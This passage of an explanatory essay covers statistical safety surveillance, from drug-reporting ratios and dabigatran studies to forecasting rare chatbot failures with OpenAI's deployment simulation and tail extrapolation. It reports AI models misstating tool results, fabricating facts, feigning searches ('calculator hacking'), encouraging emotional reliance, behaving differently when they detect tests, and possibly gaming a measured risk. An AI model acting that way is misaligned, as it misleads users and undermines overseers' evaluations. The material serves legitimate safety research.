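Reading every report closely is impossible when there are millions, so regulators also use statistics to choose which to read. Disproportionality analysis tests whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product. Suppose a regulator holds 3,400 complaints about chatbots (an invented example):

| | Mention delusions | Mention something else | Total |
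|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| All other chatbots | 60 | 2,940 | 3,000 |

The two most common measures are the proportional reporting ratio, which compares shares, and the reporting odds ratio, which compares odds:

**proportional reporting ratio = (40 ÷ 400) ÷ (60 ÷ 3,000) = 10% ÷ 2% = 5**

**reporting odds ratio = (40 ÷ 360) ÷ (60 ÷ 2,940) ≈ 5.4**

Delusions make up five times as large a share of complaints about A as of complaints about its rivals. The counts are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Dividing and multiplying the odds ratio by e^(1.96 × √(1/40 + 1/360 + 1/60 + 1/2,940)), or about 1.5, gives a 95% range of 3.6 to 8.2.

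The regulator needed no figure for how many people use each chatbot, and the identity explains why. Each of the four counts is an exposure times a harm rate times a reporting probability. Chatbot A's exposure is a factor in both the 40 and the 360, so it cancels when the regulator divides one by the other. Anything that makes A's users readier to complain in general, such as a prominent reporting button, cancels as well. If people everywhere are likelier to report a delusion than a wrong answer, that tendency affects both rows equally and cancels in the second division. What remains is:

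**reporting odds ratio = (A's rate of delusions ÷ A's rate of other harms) ÷ (rivals' rate of delusions ÷ rivals' rate of other harms)**

Reporting bias doesn't cancel out when people are especially likely to report this harm for this product. If a newspaper series about A and delusions doubled the reports from 40 to 80, the odds ratio would double to 10.9 even though A had harmed no more people.

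The ratio compares A's reports of delusions with its reports of other harms, so it can mislead badly about how dangerous A is. Suppose A has 200 million users and its rivals have 100 million between them. A then has one report of delusions per 5 million users, and its rivals have one per 1.7 million. A has a third as many reports of delusions per user as its rivals, yet its proportional reporting ratio is 5 because its users report so few other harms.

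The opposite mistake, missing a real problem, is more worrying for AI. Disproportionality analysis can't detect a model that is worse than its rivals by the same factor on every harm. If a chatbot were ten times as harmful as its rivals in every way, all its counts would be ten times as large and the ratio for each harm would be 1. The FDA warns reviewers in its guidance that finding no disproportionality doesn't rule out a problem.

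### Masking

Unrelated reports can hide a real signal, an effect pharmacologists call masking. Suppose 40 of chatbot A's 400 reports describe delusions, five times the share for its rivals. Its maker then mishandles a price change, and 1,600 customers complain about their bills. The 40 reports now make up 2% of A's 2,000 reports, the same share as for its rivals, so the ratio falls to 1 although the harm to users is unchanged.

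A surge of reports about a different product can have the same effect. If a lawsuit against chatbot B prompted 240 new reports of delusions, the rivals' share would rise from 2% (60 of 3,000) to 9.3% (300 of 3,240). A's ratio would drop to about 1.1, even though nothing about A had changed.

Once analysts know what is causing the trouble, they can remove the billing complaints or leave B out of the comparison. This is much harder in a database that covers thousands of products than in a table of four numbers. For example, in FDA counts of medical-device reports received between April and August 2026, the most common problem code was "Failure to Osseointegrate" (an implant hadn't bonded with the bone), with 174,308 reports. "Computer Software Problem" had 12,372. Compared with the whole database, almost any program that reads medical scans would seem to have a suspiciously large share of software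 faults, because these implants have no software. A comparison with other scan-reading programs would be much more informative.

The same issue arises with chatbots. A companion app will have more complaints about emotional dependence than a coding assistant, and comparing the two shows only that people use them for different things. Comparing one companion app with others could show that it is unusually bad, but if they all cause dependence at the same rate, each will have a ratio of 1.

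### Small counts

A new product may have only a handful of reports, and one or two of them can produce an enormous ratio. Bayesian methods deal with this by starting from the assumption that the product is ordinary and moving away from it only as reports accumulate. A simple version adds half a report to both the number observed and the number expected:

**shrunken ratio = (observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5)**

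In this table, the expected number is 2% of each chatbot's reports, the share for A's rivals.

| Chatbot | All reports | Reports of delusions | Expected | Plain ratio | Shrunken ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 40 | 8 | 5 | 4.8 |
| C | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 10 | 3.6 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 50 | 2.9 |

The plain ratio ranks D first because of a single complaint. Shrinking the ratios reverses the order, and A's barely changes because it is based on 40 reports. Without a correction like this, a regulator that screened 1,000 ordinary chatbots with ten reports each would find about 16 that had at least two reports of delusions by chance, all with ratios of 10 or more.

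Full Bayesian methods also produce a range, and analysts usually look at its lower end. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Post-marketing safety concerns with pirfenidone and nintedanib*, used two of these methods alongside the two plain ratios to study two drugs for pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. They had 35,804 FDA reports about pirfenidone and 20,486 about nintedanib, and they counted a reaction as a signal only if all four methods flagged it. The plain ratios are sensitive but raise more false alarms when there are few reports. The Bayesian methods raise fewer false alarms but miss some real problems and detect others later. The FDA tells its reviewers to consider a lower threshold when a reaction is serious or a product is little known, which gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. A lower threshold seems right for a new AI model too, if someone has the time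 to read the flagged reports.

### What a signal is for

The FDA defines a signal as information suggesting a new, possibly causal link between a drug and an adverse event that is likely enough "to justify further action to verify". FDA reviewers then remove duplicates, decide what counts as a case, and read the reports for other explanations. The agency publishes a list of potential signals every quarter, but a drug's appearance on it doesn't mean the FDA has concluded that the drug caused the harm.

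Wang and colleagues' results show why signals need checking. Their methods picked up side effects already on the labels, such as nausea with pirfenidone and diarrhoea with nintedanib, which suggests that the approach works. Wang and colleagues also found an unlisted signal for collapsed lungs with pirfenidone, which remained after they removed reactions they attributed to the disease. It might be a side effect, but the disease could also explain it, because nearly everyone who takes pirfenidone has scarred lungs, and scarred lungs sometimes collapse without any drug.

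A similar doubt would apply to chatbot A. People in the early stages of psychosis might prefer A because it is more agreeable, or because a forum they read recommends it. The reports would then show a true association between A and delusions, whether or not A had made the delusions worse. The ratio of 5 would be the same in both cases, but it is still a good reason to read the 40 reports and the conversations behind them.

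### Dividing by prescriptions or doses

When the FDA wants something closer to a rate, it divides reports by a partial denominator: the number of patients who received a drug, the prescriptions pharmacies dispensed, or the amount sold to wholesalers. It calls the result a reporting ratio and warns that this ratio is not an incidence rate, because many reactions go unreported. The denominator is also an estimate, since no source covers drug use in every American care setting and the agency has to project national figures from several commercial databases.

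The denominator's unit matters here as much as it does for chatbots. American pharmacies filled about 6.2 million prescriptions for the blood thinner dabigatran between October 2010 and December 2013, for 934,000 patients, according to the FDA (2014), so any reporting ratio per patient would be 6.6 times the ratio per prescription. The reports and the prescriptions also have to cover the same patients. Dividing hospital bleeds by prescriptions from retail pharmacies would make the drug look more dangerous than it is, because some hospital patients got their pills on the ward.

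A defined daily dose is the amount of a drug that an adult would typically take in a day for its main use, as set by the World Health Organization. It lets researchers add up packages of different sizes and strengths. The formula is the number of packages multiplied by the number of daily doses in each.

*Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) uses daily doses to compare spontaneous reports about two kinds of eye drops, a glaucoma treatment and artificial tears, with an active search for reactions. The spontaneous reports came from several Latin American countries over five and a half years. For the active search, staff in Peru telephoned patients up to three times over one or two months to ask about reactions.

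| | Glaucoma drops | Artificial tears |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous: reactions | 75 | 26 |
| Spontaneous: daily doses sold | 195,334,179 | 133,029,769 |
| Spontaneous: reactions per 10,000 doses | 0.0038 | 0.0020 |
| Active: reactions | 94 | 35 |
| Active: daily doses | 14,760 | 6,360 |
| Active: reactions per 10,000 doses | 63.7 | 55.0 |

Dividing one rate by the other gives the share of reactions reported, which is 0.006% (about 1 in 17,000) for the glaucoma drops and 0.004% (about 1 in 28,000) for the tears. Contreras-Salinas and colleagues call this share the "underreporting ratio", which is confusing because it rises when people report more.

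These shares are roughly 1,000 and 1,700 times lower than the 6% or so in the median study of under-reporting. Much of the gap is probably real. The phone calls mostly turned up stinging and irritation, which made up 81% of the reactions to the glaucoma drops, and hardly anyone writes to a drug company because their eye drops sting. But the method exaggerates the gap. The active search covered the first weeks of follow-up, when irritation is likeliest to come up, while the sales figures include years of use by people who had long since got used to the drops. If the 246 glaucoma patients had continued for two years without any further reactions, the active rate would have been about 5 per 10,000 doses instead of 64, and the share reported would have looked twelve times higher. Some of the doses sold were also never used. And Peru isn't among the countries that supplied the spontaneous reports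 about the glaucoma drops, so the two rates for that product come from entirely different populations. (All five researchers work for the company that makes the drops, though the result hardly flatters its reporting system.)

The kinds of reaction differed as well as the numbers. All 94 reactions to the glaucoma drops found by active search were mild, compared with 51 of the 75 spontaneous reports. Reactions missing from the label made up 3% of those found by active search and 25% of those reported spontaneously. People are more likely to report reactions that are severe or surprising.

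Spontaneous reports did have the advantage of covering more types of reaction to the glaucoma drops, 36 compared with 11 from the phone calls. A reaction that affects 1 in 10,000 people will almost never appear in a study of 246, but a system that covers everyone who uses the drops may receive a report of it.

### Following a known population

Active surveillance means following people known to have used a product and looking for harms among them, whether or not anyone reports one. The telephone study was a small example, and the FDA's Sentinel system is a much larger one. Sentinel uses insurance claims and electronic health records, which stay with the insurers and hospitals. The records show who received a drug and who later went to hospital, so they supply both the numerator and the denominator. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collaboration between the US Centers for Disease Control and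 Prevention and several health-care organisations, does similar work for vaccines.

Dabigatran became a test case for this approach soon after it was introduced. The drug competes with warfarin, which doctors had prescribed for more than half a century, and both can cause dangerous bleeding. In December 2011 the FDA (2011) announced that it was evaluating reports of serious bleeding in patients taking dabigatran. There were more reports than expected, and the large trial behind the drug's approval hadn't suggested that it caused more serious bleeding overall than warfarin.

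The agency turned to Mini-Sentinel, the pilot version of Sentinel. According to the Sentinel Initiative, it concluded in November 2012 that bleeding rates did not appear to be higher among new users of dabigatran than among new users of warfarin. Three FDA officials then wrote in the New England Journal of Medicine that the large number of reports was an example of "stimulated reporting" (summarised in Journal Watch, 2013). On this account, doctors watched the new drug closely and reported its bleeds, but tended not to report bleeds on warfarin because they were so familiar. Disproportionality analysis can't cancel this kind of bias, because the bias affects one reaction to one drug.

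Mini-Sentinel's denominator corrected a misleading count, but its results differed from those of randomized trials on bleeding in the stomach and gut. NHS's *A Comparison of Results of the US Food and Drug Administration's Mini-Sentinel* describes a pooled analysis of trials in which such bleeding was 41% more common with dabigatran than with warfarin. Mini-Sentinel had found it less than half as common with dabigatran, at 1.6 cases per 100,000 days at risk against 3.5 with warfarin.

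In May 2014 the FDA published a better study of more than 134,000 patients on Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. It matched new users of dabigatran with similar new users of warfarin. Major bleeding in the stomach and gut was 28% more common with dabigatran (95% confidence interval 14–44%), but bleeding in the brain was 66% less common, and deaths and strokes from clots were also less common. The FDA still judged that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks and did not change the label.

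Mini-Sentinel had therefore been right about the brain and wrong about the gut. It included only about 10,600 new users of dabigatran, a third of them aged 65 or under, and it hadn't allowed the FDA to adjust rigorously for differences between the two groups of patients. The agency thought age might explain the conflicting results. An invented example shows how it could:

| | Younger patients | Bleeds per 1,000 | Older patients | Bleeds per 1,000 | Overall bleeds per 1,000 |
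|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 8,000 | 6 | 2,000 | 36 | 12 |
| Old drug | 2,000 | 5 | 8,000 | 30 | 25 |

The new drug causes 20% more bleeding than the old one in both age groups, but its overall bleeding rate is less than half the old drug's because doctors mostly gave it to younger people.

The officials were probably right that publicity had inflated the reports, but they went too far in treating an unadjusted comparison as proof that publicity was the only cause. A known denominator removes one large source of error, but a regulator who has a reassuring rate may be less likely to look for others.

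### AI among the medical devices

Some AI products fall under these systems because they are medical devices, such as software for finding tumours on scans. The MHRA's *About the Yellow Card scheme* lists artificial intelligence among the devices the British scheme covers. In the United States, reports about such software have gone into the FDA's device database, MAUDE, which the agency planned to move into AEMS in May 2026. A general-purpose chatbot usually falls outside both systems, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms, because its maker doesn't sell it for diagnosis or treatment.

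Medical device makers' reports can undercount harms, and AI companies' reports on themselves could have the same weakness. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, describes a study which found that the FDA had let some manufacturers file reports that were late, wrong or missing details, so that its count fell short by 12,000 or more adverse events. This happened despite a legal duty to report and a regulator with decades of experience, so a new reporting duty on AI companies would need audits from the start.

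The categories also fit AI errors poorly. Among the FDA's device reports from April to August 2026, the code "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings" had 142,157 entries. A report of an AI system missing a tumour could reasonably go there, among many faulty readings from devices such as glucose monitors. It could also go under "Computer Software Problem", along with reports of programs that froze. Another 14,715 reports had a code meaning that no appropriate code was available. To compare AI scan readers, a regulator would first have to find the relevant reports by product name and read what had happened.

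Someone also has to notice an error before anyone can report it. A frozen program is obvious immediately, but a missed tumour may never be discovered, or may be discovered a year later, when the doctor has forgotten which software analysed the scan.

### What carries over to chatbots

An AI company has an advantage over drug regulators because its servers log every conversation. It doesn't have to estimate use from sales, which can include bottles of eye drops that nobody opens. It can also examine the conversations of people who never complain. Anthropic's classification of 1.5 million random conversations was a form of active surveillance, though it followed conversations rather than people.

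The company can also repeat the exposure. A doctor who suspects that a drug caused a life-threatening reaction can't ethically give it to the patient again. If a chatbot encouraged someone to stop taking their medicine, the company can run the same conversation through the model a thousand times, count how often it gives that advice, and then do the same with the previous version. This is a much stronger test of the model's part in the harm than anything in a drug-safety report, but it can't show whether the advice would have changed what the user did.

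Disproportionality analysis is a poor way for a company with these logs to measure a known harm. It is better suited to finding unknown harms, such as the delusions that users' emails contained hints of before OpenAI's investigators were looking for them. If staff had sorted incoming complaints by topic each week and compared the shares with those of earlier months, they might have noticed the new topic when it accounted for only a few dozen emails. Unlike a classifier, this method doesn't require anyone to have thought of the harm in advance.

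Outsiders need the method more because they have no logs. A regulator could apply it to complaints about many companies' chatbots, and researchers could apply it to public posts. Chen and colleagues calculated proportional reporting ratios for the reactions to methylphenidate that their software had found on French patient forums. They got signals for 67% of the reactions, including palpitations, which had already worried doctors, but flagging that many reactions doesn't narrow the search much. Posts about chatbots would be a problem for another reason, which is that people often write about chatbots for fun.

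The methods carry over less well to AI models because the models change more often than drugs do. A medicine stays the same for decades, and the FDA schedules its monitoring accordingly. It screens all new reports weekly for a drug's first three years and runs a statistical search at least once a year after that. OpenAI released versions of GPT-5 in August and October, and their failure rates on difficult conversations differed greatly. Most users would have moved on from the August version before enough reports had accumulated to show a signal. Pooling versions would give larger counts but could hide one bad release among several good ones. Users often don't know which version answered them, so a useful reporting form would have to record it automatically.

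AI use also has no clear equivalent of a dose. Two tablets of the same strength contain the same amount of the same drug, so researchers can ask whether people who take more of them suffer more harm. A thousand messages to a model might be a thousand requests for help with spreadsheets, or one long argument that the user is a prophet. A company could count hours of personal conversation as a rough dose, but the user and the model produce that conversation together, so an hour could be harmless for one person and dangerous for another.

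Reports are worse when no clinician is involved. When a doctor reports a reaction, the FDA can often accept the diagnosis. A chatbot user who reports "delusions" may mean that the model made things up, and a user who is deluded may not think there is anything to report. Families would be better able to notice, so a reporting system for chatbots should be easy for them to use, even though they usually can't supply the conversation.

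Sentinel works because an insurer's records show both the prescription and the hospital visit. The most serious obstacle to doing the same for chatbots is that the company has records of the conversations, the insurer has records of the hospital visit, and neither can see the other's. Researchers could recruit volunteers who agreed to share both, but that would exclude many of the people most at risk, because someone with a delusion, such as believing that a chatbot has chosen them for a secret mission, is unlikely to consent.

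Even with both usage records and hospital records, it would be hard to tell whether the heavy chatbot use or the illness came first. Studies of vaccines often compare the weeks just after an injection with other weeks in the same person's life, which removes the effect of lasting differences between people. This works because the date of an injection usually has little to do with whether the person is about to fall ill. Heavy chatbot use, however, could easily be an early symptom of mania, because people who are becoming manic sleep less and talk more. Hospital admissions would then rise after weeks of heavy use even if the chatbot had done no harm.

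A company could avoid this by giving a safety change to a random half of its users first. Both halves would contain about the same number of people who were about to fall ill, so any later difference in hospital admissions too large to be chance would be due to the change. The FDA can require a clinical trial of a drug already on sale only if it finds that a less demanding study wouldn't be enough, whereas AI companies routinely test new features on random groups of users. The companies would still need hospital records for both halves to make the comparison.

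## Estimating rare harms and forecasting them before release

User reports and follow-up studies can only begin once people are using a product. Before release, a company has only its tests, and a rare harm usually doesn't appear in them.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a new model answers 100,000 messages, drawn at random from real traffic, without one bad response. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^100,000. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3 in 100,000, so a model with a higher rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests. For any large number of trials N:

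**95% upper bound on the rate after no failures in N trials ≈ 3 ÷ N**

This is the rule of three, in which the 3 approximates the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their keyhole operations had no complications.

ChatGPT users were sending 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025. A company could release a model that passed this test without a failure but still fails on 3 in every 100,000 messages, which at that volume would be 540,000 failures a week. The true number could also be zero. To lower the upper bound to 100 failures a week, the company would need to test 540 million messages in a row without a failure.

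The rule also assumes that every failure is detected. If the classifier grading the responses misses half the failures, the bound doubles. A sample of 100,000 messages from 5,000 people is also weaker evidence than one of the same size from 100,000 people, because messages from the same person tend to be similar.

Seeing a handful of failures leaves almost as much doubt about the true failure rate as seeing none. The ranges in the first three rows below come from McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution*, and the last row uses the US CDC's table for small numbers of deaths.

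| Failures in 100,000 messages | 95% range for the rate per 100,000 | Failures a week at 18 billion messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–3.7 | 0–660,000 |
| 1 | 0.03–5.6 | 4,600–1.0 million |
| 5 | 1.6–11.7 | 290,000–2.1 million |
| 50 | 37–66 | 6.7–11.9 million |

(The top row ends at 3.7 instead of 3 because these ranges allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% at the top.)

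The usual shortcut, the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root, doesn't work when a test finds few failures or none. For one failure it gives a range of about −1 to 3, and for none it gives a range of zero width, which wrongly implies that the model never fails. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) therefore recommends that medical researchers calculate exact ranges when they have seen few adverse events or none.

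According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' guidance tells companies to use the rule of three after launch to state how common a newly reported side effect is, if nobody had it in the trials. Regulators don't want companies to use the rate of spontaneous reports, which would usually be far too low. But the rule's estimate can be far too high. If 3,000 patients took part in the trials, the bound is 1 in 1,000, even if the true rate is one in a million.

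### OpenAI's deployment simulation

A company that wants a narrower range needs a bigger sample, and the sample has to resemble what users will really type. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for getting one before a model has any users, called deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick random points in recent conversations with the current model, and keep everything up to and including a user's message.
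2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of bad behaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Grade the replies for each known kind with a fixed automated grader. The share that fails is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

They tested it on four versions of GPT-5, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The graders looked for 20 categories of bad reply. Eleven covered forbidden or harmful content, such as help with violence or encouragement of delusions. The other nine were mostly dishonesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The sample left out temporary chats, business accounts, the API, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

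This table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in bad replies per 100,000. "Lying about tools" means the model misstates or makes up what a tool returned. "Calculator hacking" means the model uses the web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something.

| Category | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
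| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts are very accurate. The last is too low by a factor of 21. The behaviour was forecast to nearly disappear, but it tripled. The error on emotional reliance may matter more to users. In 100 million replies, OpenAI would have expected 10,600 to encourage an unhealthy attachment, but 32,100 would have done so. Across the three releases forecast, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

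#### Against difficult prompts

OpenAI's existing method was to test each new model on difficult prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared how well this method and the simulation predicted whether a category of forbidden content would become more or less common. Over the three releases, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly for 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so for 7.

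Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts were ties on extremist content. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so they couldn't predict whether the rate in real use would rise or fall, though it changed by factors of up to 18. Without the ties, the difficult prompts were right 7 times out of 10, which is still clearly worse. When smaller changes are included, the gap narrows to 16 right out of 27 for the difficult prompts, against 20.

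#### Against assuming that nothing changes

The simulation did no better overall than simply assuming that each rate would stay where it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. The test of its overall advantage gave p = 0.66, meaning that a result at least this favourable would occur about two times in three if the simulation had no advantage.

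Williams and colleagues point out that many of the rates were similar for the two models, which favors a forecast of no change. The simulation was closer than that forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Safety teams care most about these categories, but nobody knows in advance which they will be, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on categories selected because they changed. The scoring also gives the most weight to common faults. Fabricated facts and calculator hacking counted heavily against the simulation, lying about tools counted heavily in its favor, and self-harm barely affected the result.

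The paper reports several versions of the forecasts. OpenAI registered the first set on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, its researchers made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. They later found and corrected two mistakes. One was a copying error that gave the previous model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look better than it was.

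| Forecasts | p, against the previous rate | p, against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised after release, before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Only the first row is a pre-release forecast in the ordinary sense, and it didn't clearly outperform either alternative. The researchers say that the 0.047 figure shouldn't count as confirmation.

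#### Where the errors came from

To find the source of the errors, they simulated GPT-5.4 a second time, on its own conversations. A faithful simulation would reproduce the real rates, so any gap has to come from the simulation. They then compared GPT-5.4's replies in its own users' conversations with its replies in conversations from the previous model's users, to see how much the change in conversations mattered. The biggest errors came from the simulation. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

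They suspect that the main cause was software that ran the model differently from the live product, and they have since dealt with it. Tools are a harder problem, because a reply that depends on a web search or a user's files can't be reproduced without them, and giving an untested model access to live systems would be reckless. For coding agents, OpenAI had a second model simulate the tools, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only network connections. A judge model was then shown a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these resources and 49.5% when it had them. A rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell the runs apart.

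That is good evidence of realism, although the simulated replies still have to produce the right rates. A close forecast for a later model would be better evidence. The rate being forecast also changes over time, and a single model's bad behaviour often varied more from week to week than from one model to the next. The same graders count failures before and after release, so if they miss half of them both times, the forecast will look accurate even though the real rate is twice as high.

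#### Two advantages over ordinary tests

Models can often detect when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to classify conversations, it labelled as tests 5.4% of the real ones, 5.1% of the simulated ones, and about 99–100% of those from standard evaluations. A low failure rate in a simulation is therefore less likely than one in a standard evaluation to result from the model detecting the test.

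The simulation can also find faults nobody has thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later simulated that release, their automated search found it. This is only one case, though, and the fault was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and their search of about 700,000 real conversations found none. The rule of three would put the bound about seven times lower. They set theirs higher because they assumed the search would need ten examples to detect a new pattern, and they allowed for several new kinds at once.

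OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Across 18 billion messages a week, a fault just below that rate would still occur almost 90,000 times.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Regulators and academics have no access to OpenAI's traffic, but they can use the public WildChat collection. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) ran the simulation on about 100,000 WildChat conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the results with the company's private figures.

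The predictions from WildChat were better than one might expect, given that its conversations were collected in 2023 and 2024. Of these predictions, 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In the main study's comparison of three models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent conversations. The WildChat predictions were also right 64% of the time about which of two models would do worse in a given category, compared with 50% for guessing. So an outsider could use WildChat to tell roughly whether a fault affects one reply in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand, but not to tell reliably whether one model is slightly safer than another.

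Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge, for example, whether the model knew that a statement was false. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error in the dishonesty categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, though the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Errors were about 37 times larger in six categories connected with tools and longer tasks than in the rest. WildChat contains little such use. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a greeting.

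Sheahan and Carroll then compared 15 models from four companies on the same 10,000 prompts, which no company can do with private data. A GPT-5.4 judge marked each reply as misaligned or not by its own standard. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings of those models almost matched (a rank correlation of 0.97).

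The sample of ordinary chat is too small to reveal which models are dangerous. Even after 10,000 clean replies, the rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000 by the rule of three. GPT-5.4 gives unsafe replies about self-harm at a rate of 3.7 per 100,000, so a sample of 10,000 would most likely contain none. The WildChat ranking must therefore reflect common faults. Its agreement with Petri's overall scores suggests that those scores may largely reflect common faults too, a possibility that Sheahan and Carroll also raise. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. Replacing it with an older OpenAI model hardly changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out bias because both judges are OpenAI models.

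An outside group that repeats this has no private figures to check its results against. OpenAI has provided that check for its own models, but the error could be larger for a company whose customers use its models differently.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts in a small test

Simulation can estimate a harm rate only if it produces at least a few failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to forecast failures from a test that has none. The method relies on the fact that a model can give different replies to the same prompt. If one prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful reply and another has a 1 in 100 million chance, a plain test counts both as passes when both get safe replies. Jones and colleagues measure the probability of a harmful reply for each prompt and study how the highest probabilities grow as the test gets bigger.

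Here is an invented example:

| Number of prompts | Chance that the worst one gets a harmful reply |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 3 |

Each tenfold increase in prompts halves the number of zeros. A company that had measured the first two rows could estimate the others if the pattern continued. If it had given the model each of the 1,000 prompts once, it would probably have seen no failures.

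The method turns each probability p into a score and fits a straight line to the ten highest:

**score = −log(−log p)**

**log(share of prompts that score higher than s) ≈ a × s + b**

To forecast the worst of n prompts, one sets the share to 1/n and solves for s, which gives −(log n + b) ÷ a. The main assumption is that the tail, meaning the rare prompts with the highest scores, follows a straight line on this scale. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records, gives some reason to expect this pattern, which is called a Gumbel tail. The test prompts must also come from the same source as those the model will receive after release.

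#### How accurate it was

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, had a model write large numbers of prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for as many as 90,000, then checked the forecasts against the full set. When they forecast misuse across 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Of all their forecasts for the single worst prompt, 72% were within a factor of ten.

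A factor of ten is a generous margin, since a forecast of 1 in 1,000 counts as a success if the actual rate is anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The average error for the worst prompt was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by far more than a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low, which is the worse error for safety, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

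Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, because it can be computed in a single pass, although a model could give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole replies and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly forecast whether at least one prompt would succeed more than half the time.

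Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of about 1,000. Extrapolating from a test of 1,000 prompts to one week of ChatGPT use would mean a factor of 18 million. They think the line could be extended further, which may be true, but the forecast error caused by a wrong slope grows with every extra factor of ten.

#### Where the straight line fails

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real WildChat prompts labeled "toxic". They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, in one example by a factor of about 60.

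Their explanation is that a small test can miss an entire type of prompt. Suppose that 1 prompt in 5,000 belongs to an unusually dangerous type. A test of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing none of these. If it contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, however well it fits them. A week of ChatGPT traffic would contain 3.6 million such dangerous prompts. The prompts in the earlier study were probably more alike, because a model wrote all the prompts for each substance from the same instructions. Real traffic is far more varied, so the eleven failures are a better guide to what a company should expect.

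Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its failures follow the line. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. They have tried it only on models much smaller than the leading ones. A model could also learn to score well on the measured risk without becoming safer, so they recommend checking the model with measures that the training never used.

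#### Making rare failures common

Another approach is to make failures happen more often and then correct for it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) alters a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful replies more readily, samples from this unsafe version, and weights each reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the unsafe version writes a harmful reply 1 time in 10 and the original would write it 1 time in 10,000, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. With this method, the researchers could measure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples, and they generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than if they had queried the original model repeatedly. Pinterest's weighting of risky images rests on the same principle.

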